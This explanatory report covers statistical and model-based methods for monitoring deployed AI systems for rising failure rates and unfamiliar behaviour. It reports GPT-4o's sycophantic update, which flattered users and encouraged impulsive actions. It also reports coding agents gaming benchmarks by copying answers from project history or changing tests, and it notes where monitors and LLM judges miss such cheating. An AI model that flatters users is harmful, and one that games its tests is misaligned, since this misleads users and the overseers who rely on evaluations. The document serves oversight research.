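p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≈ 0.00107 − 0.00034 = 0.00073

per reply. The threshold of 100 has a logarithm of 4.61, and 4.61/0.00073 is about 6,300 graded replies. On average, about 2.2 of those would be failures, so the alarm should come after two or three.

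The actual average is somewhat longer, about 7,800 replies, because the evidence jumps at each failure and usually overshoots the threshold. Two failures trigger the alarm if they both occur in about the first 4,300 replies. Otherwise, three failures trigger it if they all occur in the first 13,400. The chance of an alarm by reply 13,400 is about 86%.

Two failures can be enough to support a conclusion, because at the forecast rate the chance of two or more in 4,300 replies is only about 0.26%. A person can also quickly read two or three conversations to check that the grader was right.

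The study's live sample averaged about 50,000 conversations a day. At that pace, collecting 7,800 replies takes less than four hours, but users keep encountering the failure during that time.

### When the true rate is unknown

Nobody knows the true rate in advance, and a bad guess can delay or prevent the alarm. If the developer tests for twice the forecast when the true rate is about 21 times the forecast, each failure only doubles the evidence, and the alarm takes roughly 20,000 replies instead of 6,300. Guessing too high is worse, because a test designed for 35.2 per 100,000 loses evidence on average whenever the true rate is below about 11. If calculator hacking had occurred at three times its forecast rate, this test would probably never have raised an alarm.

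The developer can avoid choosing a single rate by running several tests and averaging their evidence. Suppose five tests are set for rates 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the forecast. If the forecast is correct, the average of five fair games is still a fair game, so an alarm at 100 keeps its 1% guarantee. The average reaches 100 as soon as any one test reaches 500, even if the others have fallen to nearly zero. For calculator hacking, the test for 16 times the forecast would reach 500 in roughly 8,600 replies. By the same rough calculation, not knowing the true rate adds about 2,300 replies to the delay.

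Smaller increases take far longer to detect. The table is for the same forecast of 1.7 per 100,000, the same threshold and, again, a developer who tests for the right rate.

| True rate per 100,000 | Multiple of the forecast | Approximate replies before an alarm | Average failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 1.5 | 2,500,000 | 64 |
| 3.4 | 2 | 700,000 | 24 |
| 8.5 | 5 | 67,000 | 6 |
| 35.2 | 20.7 | 6,300 | 2 |

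A developer who grades 10,000 replies a day would detect the largest increase on the first day, a fivefold increase in about a week, a doubling in ten weeks, and a 1.5-fold increase in about eight months. Few developers would want an alarm for a 1.5-fold increase, since OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by that much.

### Failures that begin later

A running product responds slowly to a failure that starts after a long period of good behaviour. If GPT-5.4 had matched its forecast for 100,000 graded replies, the evidence would typically have shrunk to less than a trillionth. If an update then raised the failure rate to 35.2, the alarm would take about 45,000 more replies to go off, most of them needed to bring the evidence back to 1.

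A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the evidence fall below 1. Engineers developed the method in the 1950s to monitor factory production. It uses the logarithm of the evidence, S, and updates it after each reply:

S = max(0, S + ln(multiplier))

The alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen threshold, such as ln 100. On average, a failure that starts on day 30 now takes no longer to detect than one that starts at launch.

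The disadvantage of a CUSUM chart is that the 1% lifetime limit on false alarms no longer holds, because the chart in effect starts a new test at every reply and one of those tests will eventually produce a false alarm. The useful measure is therefore the average time between false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a general result that this average is at least 1/α replies, so an α of 0.01 guarantees an average of only 100 replies.

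For rare failures, the actual average time between false alarms is much longer. In the calculator-hacking example, a false alarm usually requires two failures within about 4,300 replies of each other. At the forecast rate, that happens about once in 850,000 replies, or every 17 days if the developer grades 50,000 replies a day. Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 makes false alarms roughly a tenth as common and delays detection by only about 3,100 more replies. Most developers monitoring 20 types of failure would find that worthwhile.

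### Testing for harm instead of any change

A developer could instead raise an alarm whenever live data stop resembling the old data. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue against this because many changes do no harm, and unnecessary alarms lead to expensive investigation or retraining. Their test asks only whether the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance, ε. It has three steps:

1. Before release, use graded cases to calculate an upper confidence bound, U, on the normal error rate.
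2. As graded live cases arrive, calculate a lower confidence bound, L, on the live error rate, using a method that remains valid however often the developer checks it.
3. Raise the alarm if L is greater than U + ε.

If the total false-alarm allowance is 5%, the developer might give 2.5% to each bound. Unlike the likelihood ratio, this test requires no guess about the new error rate. It also works for measures other than yes-or-no failures if they have fixed limits, such as a score between 0 and 1.

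In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, distorted the images, and set an alarm for when the error rate rose by more than 10 points. Moving and skewing the digits consistently triggered the alarm, though a person would probably find those images the easiest to read. Motion blur and added zigzag lines did not consistently trigger it. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs and monitored how often a model's prediction sets contained the right answer. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently reduced that rate by more than the tolerated five points. A monitor for visible changes in the images could not have distinguished the harmful distortions from the harmless ones.

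A five-percentage-point tolerance would be useless for calculator hacking, because even the realised rate was only 0.035%. For rare failures, the developer can use a relative tolerance and raise an alarm when L exceeds (1 + ε)U. With ε = 1, the alarm requires evidence that the rate has more than doubled.

When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can delay the alarm. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of its first 10,000 live cases and 20% of those that follow. With a tolerance of five points, the running average does not pass 10% until another 5,000 cases have arrived, and L passes it later still. Restarting the test regularly reduces this delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a change-detection method to the same problem, and the method's expected delay is shorter when the average loss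 rises more.

### Missing and late labels

All these tests require each reply to be labelled as a failure or a success. An automated grader can label a chatbot's reply within seconds, but in other uses the label comes much later. If a hospital model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, the outcome may not be known for up to two weeks. If the test needs 500 cases and the hospital admits 100 patients a day, the alarm comes after about 19 days instead of five.

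Labels that arrive in a biased order can cause false alarms, though lateness alone does not. Users may report bad answers within minutes, while reviewers take a week to confirm that the other answers were good. A test that uses each label as soon as it arrives will then start with far too many failures. The developer can prevent this by choosing the cases at random beforehand and adding them to the test in their original order, even if that means waiting for some labels.

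When testing for an increase in the failure rate, the developer can count cases that never get labeled as successes. This cannot make a false alarm more likely, but it may hide a real failure. Leaving those cases out is riskier because it can inflate the measured failure rate. If reviewers label every complaint but skip half of the ordinary conversations, the rate will look nearly twice as high as it is.

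### Correcting machine labels with a few true ones

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines careful human labels, which are expensive, with cheap machine labels that may be wrong. A labelling model assesses many live cases, and people assess a small random sample of them. The difference between the human and machine labels on that sample shows how far to correct the machine's overall figure.

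For example, suppose the machine labels imply that a chatbot answers 12% of 1,500 questions wrongly. On another 100 questions, people find 15% wrong answers, while the machine labels give only 10%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%), or 17%. In general, the estimate is

η × (machine error rate on the large set) + (true error rate on the small set) − η × (machine error rate on the small set)

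The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the labelling model. At η = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. Zhang and colleagues choose η from earlier data, so it cannot depend on the cases being assessed. The estimate is then correct on average even if the model is poor, because the model's bias appears in both terms that use its labels and cancels. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and prove that the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

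The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. They compared three monitors. One used the combined method, one used only the true labels, and one used no live labels. The first experiment gradually added noise to photographs until an image classifier's error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and the one with only true labels at about step 800. The monitor with no live labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment.

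Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, was also monitored on multiple-choice and similar questions that became harder from step 200. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor that combined true labels with model-generated labels raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for true labels alone. Better labelling models shortened the delay, with the average alarm at step 509 for the weakest model and step 450 for GPT-4.1. When the questions stayed the same, the false alarm rate remained below the 15% target.

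These gains are useful but modest. At step 500, the monitor had used 220 true labels since the error rate passed the limit, compared with 250 for the simpler method. The main experiments also allowed a total false-alarm chance of up to 25%, which is high for a system that might trigger a rollback. Adding machine labels can even slow detection, because the combined estimate can take a wider range of values and its confidence bound has to allow for this. Machine labels help only when they are accurate enough to outweigh this effect.

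The small sample is the main difficulty for rare failures. At 35.2 failures per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 30% chance of containing any, so it gives little information about how many failures the grader misses. The developer would have to label many more replies, or oversample suspicious ones and correct for the oversampling.

### Model disagreement as a substitute for labels

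When true labels are unavailable, a monitor can use disagreement between models instead. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes one such method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It avoids training a separate ensemble by replacing the network's last layer with one that represents a range of plausible versions of that layer.

Before release, D3M draws many small batches of familiar cases. For each batch, it samples versions of the model, calculates how often each version's answers differ from the main model's, and records the largest of these disagreement rates. This gives a distribution of normal values. After release, D3M does the same for a batch of live cases and raises an alarm if the largest rate is higher than, for example, 90% of the normal values.

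The researchers tested D3M on three datasets on which the model was known to perform worse: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a new collection of everyday photographs, and microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals. They compared it with several other monitors, including Detectron, an earlier method that trains models to disagree after release. The table shows how often each monitor detected the drop in performance from batches of 10, 20 or 50 cases, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

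| Data | D3M: 10 / 20 / 50 cases | Detectron: 10 / 20 / 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% / 25% / 69% | 24% / 57% / 82% |
| Photographs | 40% / 45% / 74% | 37% / 54% / 83% |
| Lymph nodes | 89% / 93% / 99% | 97% / 100% / 96% |

Detectron did better in most of these comparisons, but it needs the original training data and further training during monitoring. D3M needs neither, which is an advantage when the training data are confidential medical records. D3M's results were also less stable. On batches of 50 heart-disease cases, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points, so a single hospital's result could be far from the average of 69%.

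In two further tests, the model used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. In the first, the researchers trained it on records from before 2018 and monitored it on later six-month periods. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few false alarms. In the second, they trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages to the live data. Performance fell as their share grew, and all the methods detected the larger changes.

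None of these experiments involved a language model writing free text, where even deciding whether two answers disagree is difficult. The 10% false-alarm rate is per batch, so a hospital that checked a new batch every week would get about five false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

### Why labels or assumptions are necessary

When postage prices rise, the correct answers to questions about postage change, even if the questions stay the same. A monitor without labels can't detect this kind of change, because it receives the same data it would have received if the answers had not changed.

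A monitor that relies only on a model's inputs, outputs, stated confidence and disagreement with other models cannot distinguish between two worlds that differ only in the right answers. These signals are identical in both worlds, so the monitor has the same chance of raising an alarm in each. If that chance is 1% when the model is right, it is also 1% when the model is wrong. More data or a better algorithm cannot change this.

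Label-free methods therefore have to assume something about how right answers relate to inputs. The proofs for D3M assume that the right answer to each input stays the same after release. Even then, if the plausible versions of the model disagree at least as much on familiar cases as on live ones, the method's detection rate is no better than roughly its false-alarm rate, however many cases it examines. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternative versions fit the familiar data equally well.

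The label-free monitor in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues uses a substitute for the true error, such as the model's uncertainty. It relies on a different assumption, that the substitute's mistaken warnings in live use won't exceed its mistaken warnings on the original data plus the live errors it misses. Checking this would require live labels, which the method is meant to do without. So even a few true labels are valuable, because they can reveal a change in the right answers that no amount of unlabelled data would show.

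### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

True labels are also of little use if they measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

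Offline tests generally looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

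The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

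In its first post, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it wrote that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so the ratings could improve while the advice got worse.

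A sequential test of users' ratings would not have helped, because if people preferred the new version, more data would only have made OpenAI more confident in releasing it. A test using a grader for sycophancy could have needed only a small sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader had forecast sycophantic replies at 1% and the live rate was 3%. The likelihood-ratio test would have needed about 350 graded replies to raise an alarm at α = 0.01, and ChatGPT had far more traffic than that in the first hour. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results looked good.

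## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and new kinds of behaviour

OpenAI had not forecast how often GPT-4o would be sycophantic, so it had nothing to compare with the rate in live use. The same is true of any failure that nobody has thought to list. To find such failures, developers look for anything that differs from the records. They can score each input for how unusual it is, test whether a whole batch of inputs has changed, or sort conversations and actions into groups and look for a new group.

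### Scores for single inputs

The simplest novelty score is the model's confidence. Suppose a bank uses a model to sort messages into questions about cards, loans and mortgages. For a message about a lost card, the model might give these categories probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. For a message about a tax form, it might give 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A detector that flags any message whose highest probability is below 0.5 would flag the message about the tax form.

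Other detectors use the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an input before it chooses an answer. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar numbers. The developer stores the numbers for familiar inputs and measures how far a new input lies from them. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which allows for how much each number normally varies:

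D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new input's representation, μ is the average representation of familiar inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in a representation vary and how they vary together.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which average zero and vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input at (10, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and an input at (0, 4) has a distance of 4. The second input is closer to the average in straight-line distance but much more unusual, because the second number rarely varies that much. For a classifier, developers usually calculate a separate average for each class and use the distance to the closest one.

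A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new input to one of the closest recorded inputs, such as the tenth closest. It works better than Mahalanobis distance when familiar inputs form irregular groups. If half the records lie near −10 and half near +10, an input at 0 is at the overall average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, even though its nearest recorded neighbours are about 10 away.

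A likelihood score is a generative model's estimate of how probable an input is. Language models can compute this for text, so a developer can flag messages whose words have an unusually low average probability. But this check can miss some unusual messages. A page containing one word repeated 500 times gets a high probability because the word is easy to predict once the pattern is clear, though hardly any user would send it.

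### Why the scores miss new inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that small adjustments will not fix scores based on confidence or distance. Low confidence means that the model gives none of its known answers a high probability, and a large distance means that its representation of the input is unusual. An input can come from a completely different source and still produce high confidence and a small distance.

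For example, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The bank's software could similarly place a message from a customer being blackmailed over card debts among ordinary card questions, because it learned only to separate cards from loans and mortgages.

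Even when the representation contains the relevant differences, the developer may not know which ones to use. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful parts of the representation raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the parts that helped detect one collection of new images made other collections harder to detect. To choose well, the developer would need examples of the new inputs in advance.

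Confidence scores can fail to separate familiar images from new ones. Photographs from the familiar collection often get low confidence if they show several objects, while some new images get high confidence. Across 14 image models, thresholds on confidence-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of new ones on average.

The results for text were worse. Li and colleagues used BART, an older language model trained on a collection called MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. They tested the confidence scores on two other collections, SNLI and QNLI, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs. A random score would have accepted 95% of the pairs from each. With the confidence scores, the threshold accepted more than 95% of pairs from SNLI and more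 than 92% from QNLI.

Accepting SNLI examples may do no harm, because the task is the same with different sentences and BART may answer them well. The task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which BART had not learned to do.

Likelihood has a different problem, which is that improving a model of familiar data can make it worse at detecting new data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns −2 and +2 the same low likelihood, though +2 is far more likely to be new. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, assigns lower likelihoods to higher numbers and reaches 0.92.

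Several popular remedies also have weaknesses. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can signal a new input, but they disagree less as their training data grow, even when the input is just as new. Developers can train a model to be unsure about a collection of unusual examples, but in one of the researchers' tests this reduced accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. They can also add an "anything else" class, but this works only if its examples resemble the new inputs that later arrive. A classifier whose extra class contained cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice.

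### Limits in theory and usefulness in practice

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings, a detector that learns only from familiar data cannot get close to the best possible error rate for every kind of new data. These include some settings where familiar and new inputs overlap.

The best rule for detecting unfamiliar messages depends on how much they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose half of live messages come from a new group of users, and 10% of familiar messages are about tax. If the new users write only about tax, the best detector flags every tax message and is wrong 5% of the time. If they write only about astrology, which familiar messages never mention, the best detector accepts every tax message and makes no errors. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so the developer can't work out which rule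 to use from familiar data alone, however much there is.

Fang and colleagues also noted that the conditions behind their impossibility proofs may not hold in some practical situations, and they identified settings in which a detector can learn. A detector can be useful without recognising every possible novelty.

The practical case for these scores rests mostly on their low cost. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) favours post-hoc detectors, which work on a finished model, because they suit many kinds of model, leave its performance unchanged and avoid expensive retraining. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that such surrogates can still reveal meaningful changes in performance, but accept that nobody fully understands where the methods work. Li and colleagues agree that training on large and varied data generally improves detection, but in their tests even the largest model left an error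 of more than 5% that no detector could remove.

This suggests that the scores can be worth running when the novelty is obvious, but it doesn't answer the objection that they measure the wrong thing. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that post-hoc scores often stop improving when new inputs are close in meaning to familiar ones, which is common for a chatbot.

Detectors can also perform poorly outside images and text. *MOOD* (2026) tested them in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. The best had an average AUROC of 0.531, and even detectors trained with examples of the new materials averaged only about 0.54. The paper also reports that AUROC tracked the gap in the model's average error. If so, the detectors worked better where new materials increased the model's error more, which is where developers most need them.

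*AP-OOD* (2026) describes novelty detection for natural language as underexplored and distinguishes it from hallucination detection, which looks for questions that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully. The two can flag different questions, because a model may answer an unfamiliar question correctly or make up an answer to a familiar one.

### Testing a whole batch

A developer can often detect a change across a thousand messages that they couldn't see in any one of them. They can use a two-sample test to compare a batch of live inputs with a batch from the records and check whether chance could explain the difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one measurement of each input, such as its length, and finds the value where the share of inputs below it differs most between the two batches.

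Suppose 70% of 1,000 recorded messages are shorter than 50 words, compared with 62% of 1,000 live ones. The gap of 8 percentage points exceeds the test's threshold of 6.1 points at a 5% false-alarm rate, so message lengths have probably changed. If the developer tests 20 measurements, each test needs a lower false-alarm rate, such as 0.25%, to keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5%.

In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of applying such tests to images, which have too many pixels to test one by one. It worked best to pass both batches through an already trained classifier and compare its outputs.

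Even when batches are large enough for harmless changes to trigger alarms, the test can miss rare dangerous messages. With 100,000 messages in each batch, the threshold falls to 0.6 percentage points, so a harmless change in how people phrase requests can trigger an alarm. With a million in each batch, the threshold is still about 0.19 points. If 100 of those million messages are of a dangerous new kind, they change any share by at most 0.01 points, and the test will almost certainly miss them.

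### Betting against an unchanged world

A developer who repeats a batch test every day will eventually get a false alarm, for the same reason as with failure counts. Conformal martingales avoid this by accumulating evidence case by case. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a series of bets that conditions have changed.

The developer gives every case a strangeness score, such as its distance from its nearest neighbour or the size of the model's error. For each new case, p is roughly the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. If the new score is the fifth highest of 100, p is about 0.05. As long as the order of the cases does not matter, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

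The bettor starts with £1 and bets that each new case will be strange, which multiplies the money by 1.5 − p each time. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%. If every new case is stranger than all the earlier ones, p stays close to zero and the money passes £100 after 12 cases.

Smaller bets work better when the change is smaller. If only 5% of new cases are extremely strange and the rest are normal, the bettor above will lose money over time. A bettor who stakes a quarter as much would reach £100 after about 1,350 cases. Prinster and colleagues don't know in advance which bet will make money, so they divide the money among bets on low p, bets on high p and no bet, and keep moving some of it between them.

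### Separating harmless shifts from harmful ones

A standard conformal martingale raises an alarm at any lasting change that affects its scores, including changes for the better. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change, but the training data already covered such patients well and their risk is easier to predict. If the hospital starts to see patients far older than those in the training data, the predictions may be poor. If a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the right prediction for a child changes even though the children look the same in the records.

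WATCH runs two martingales to tell these situations apart. The first uses only the inputs, and the second also uses the true outcomes. When the first detects a change, the second starts weighting the earlier cases to match the new mix of inputs. If the weighting accounts for the change, the second does not raise an alarm.

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | A mild shift that weighting can correct |
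| Detects a change | Alarm | Inputs too different from the records to correct |
| No change | Alarm | The right answers have changed |

In one test on records of medical spending, the researchers changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The change made the model's prediction intervals more reliable, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. In another test, they brightened photographs. WATCH did not react to slight brightening, reacted to moderate brightening without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm when the brightening was severe and affected 70% of the images.

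Prinster and colleagues also changed which answers were right and counted the cases before each method raised an alarm. They compared their method with the error-rate tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the tolerance for harmless increases in the error rate set to zero. The table gives average delays for the weighted version of each method. For the first two columns of results, the methods were set to have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. For the last two, they were allowed one false alarm in about 20,000 cases on average.

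| Data | Martingale, 1% limit | Error-rate test, 1% limit | Martingale, repeated alarms | Error-rate test, repeated alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was at least three times as fast under the stricter limit. A developer who can accept occasional false alarms gains much less from it, and gains nothing on the bicycle data.

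Early versions of the paper omitted an assumption from a central theorem, and the researchers later published a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem allows each new case to depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

The tests used small networks on tabular data and images, not chatbots. WATCH also needs the true outcomes, so it has the same labelling problem that limits other monitors. It treats a shift as harmless when the model's predictions remain reliable, but does not account for how much damage each remaining error can do.

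### Grouping live conversations

None of these tests shows a developer what is new. For that, someone has to look at the conversations, and a large service has far too many to read. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, built a system that groups them first. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
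2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers.
3. A method called k-means divides the conversations into k groups. It assigns each to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. A language model names and summarises each group, then arranges the groups into broader categories for people to explore.

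The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

Grouping conversations can reveal harm that no single conversation shows. Clio found a large group in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable on its own, but Anthropic's staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it did not expect its earlier tests to have covered every risk.

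Clio is much weaker on rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Privacy rules can make this worse, because Clio removes small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives the example of groups with fewer than 50 conversations. The smallest failure rate that OpenAI's audit was designed to detect reliably is 2.86 per 100,000 conversations, or about 29 in a million. With a threshold of 50, Clio would discard those 29 conversations even if it had grouped them all correctly. Anthropic switches this rule off for safety investigations, which only a few authorised staff can see.

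Using too few groups can also hide new patterns. *TraceDance* (2026) applied Clio's approach to 20,000 sessions with the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw, dividing them into 20 subject areas and, separately, 20 types of task. Each group therefore averaged 1,000 sessions, so something new in 20 sessions could easily go unnoticed in a familiar group. The groups also describe what users wanted done, not how the agent did it. *TraceDance* classifies the agent's conduct using a catalogue written in advance, with entries such as blaming the environment for a failure that the agent caused.

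A group of conversations may also look new when nothing has changed. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) found that when a language model invents the labels, shuffling the conversations changes the results. It therefore forms many groups with k-means and uses the language model only to decide which ones to merge. *LumiMAS* (2025), which lets a model describe new failures of multi-agent systems in its own words, suggests grouping the descriptions afterwards to make them more consistent. To compare this week's groups with last week's, a developer could keep last week's group centres fixed and look for conversations far from all of them.

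### Comparing what agents do

Strange actions are common in agents' work, and most are harmless. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, therefore look for actions that are more common in one group than in others, such as one model compared with several models on the same tasks. A language model summarises each action without the details of the task, so that searching for a function in one program looks like searching for one in another. The software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each point on the map it calculates

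Δ = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A person reads actions from the areas where Δ is high and decides whether anything is wrong.

The method found a failure that nobody had reported. Commit0 tests programming ability by removing code from a project and having an agent rewrite it. The project's history still contained the original code, and the map showed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 was unusually active there and had been copying the answers. After the test's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 points.

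In this test and two others, Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to find the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Test | How the agent cheated | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copied the original code from the history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks with no honest solution) | Changed the tests | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (repairs to real software) | Looked up the repair in the history | 3 | 29 |

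The method saves reviewers a lot of reading, but these failures were common. A reviewer reading at random would have found even the hardest one within about 91 actions, whereas a chatbot failure may occur once in 35,000 replies. The table also measures the effort needed to find known failures, not the share of all failures that the method would miss. For example, if every model cheats equally often, the map shows no difference between groups.

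### Audits by language models

A developer can instead give a language model many conversations and ask it to report any misconduct, including kinds not on a list. When Williams and colleagues ran their audit on live GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed the audit would detect any new type of misaligned behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of why that assumption is risky. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent searched a project's history for the answer to its task. The model described this as "a routine investigation step" and identified it as cheating only after the researchers gave it a report that described the problem. An auditor that makes this mistake once may make it on every instance of the behaviour.

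This result came from one judge with its own instructions, so it does not show that OpenAI's audit missed anything. But it suggests a useful division of labour, in which people identify a new kind of failure from a few unusual examples and then add those examples to the language model's instructions. On ImpossibleBench, this raised the AUROC of weaker judges by up to 6.5 points.

### When nearly every flag is false

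Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are both new and harmful. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- real cases flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

Only about one flag in 527 is real. At one minute per flag, a reviewer would need about 835 hours to read them all. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% while the detector still caught as many real cases. None of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested comes anywhere near that rate.

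Grouping the flags can make the work manageable. If software sorts them into 500 groups of about 100 and a reviewer reads five messages from each, the reviewer has 2,500 messages to read, which takes about 42 hours. If the 95 real cases involve the same new failure and land in one group, they will make up most of that group, and the reviewer will almost certainly notice them.

If they are scattered across the groups, the reviewer should expect to read about five of them, the same as from 2,500 flags chosen at random, and each will look like an isolated oddity. If there were only one catastrophic message, there would be a 95% chance that the reviewer never read it.

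The developer can instead rank the flags by severity. Suppose a grader scores how harmful each flagged exchange appears, and the top 1% of flags, about 500, include 80% of the real cases. The reviewer then finds 76 real cases in a little over eight hours, and about one in seven of the flags reviewed is a real case. The reviewer misses the 19 cases that the grader ranked too low, as well as the five that the detector never flagged. Those 19 may be the most important to find, since a grader is most likely to underrate a kind of harm that nobody has described to it.

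Tamkin and colleagues used severity scores to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, they compared the average score that a language model gave for concerning content with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Comparing them by group revealed errors by the classifiers, which had flagged harmless statistics about Dungeons & Dragons characters but only 31% of one group of role-play conversations about sensitive themes. The comparison would still miss a harm that the language model scored low and the classifiers did not flag.

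### Harm in familiar requests

Better novelty detection would solve only part of this problem. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages are new in some way, including the same 100 harmful ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 10,000, but 99% of them would be harmless, such as questions about a newly released film, so the developer would need to judge separately which messages are harmful.

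Familiar requests can also lead to harm. People had asked ChatGPT for advice on their plans long before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, so a detector that checked only their messages would have missed the change when the replies became flattering. Hodoscope's comparison of groups suits this case better because it examines the model's behaviour. The developer can treat the old and new models' replies to similar requests as two groups and read the kinds of reply that have become more common, though a person still has to recognise that the warmer replies give worse advice.

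## Combining the forecast with the three live signals

A failure rate above the forecast shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. A developer can often narrow down the cause by also looking at unfamiliar groups of conversations, which show that use has changed, though not necessarily in a harmful way. Looking at both may also reveal a failure much sooner.

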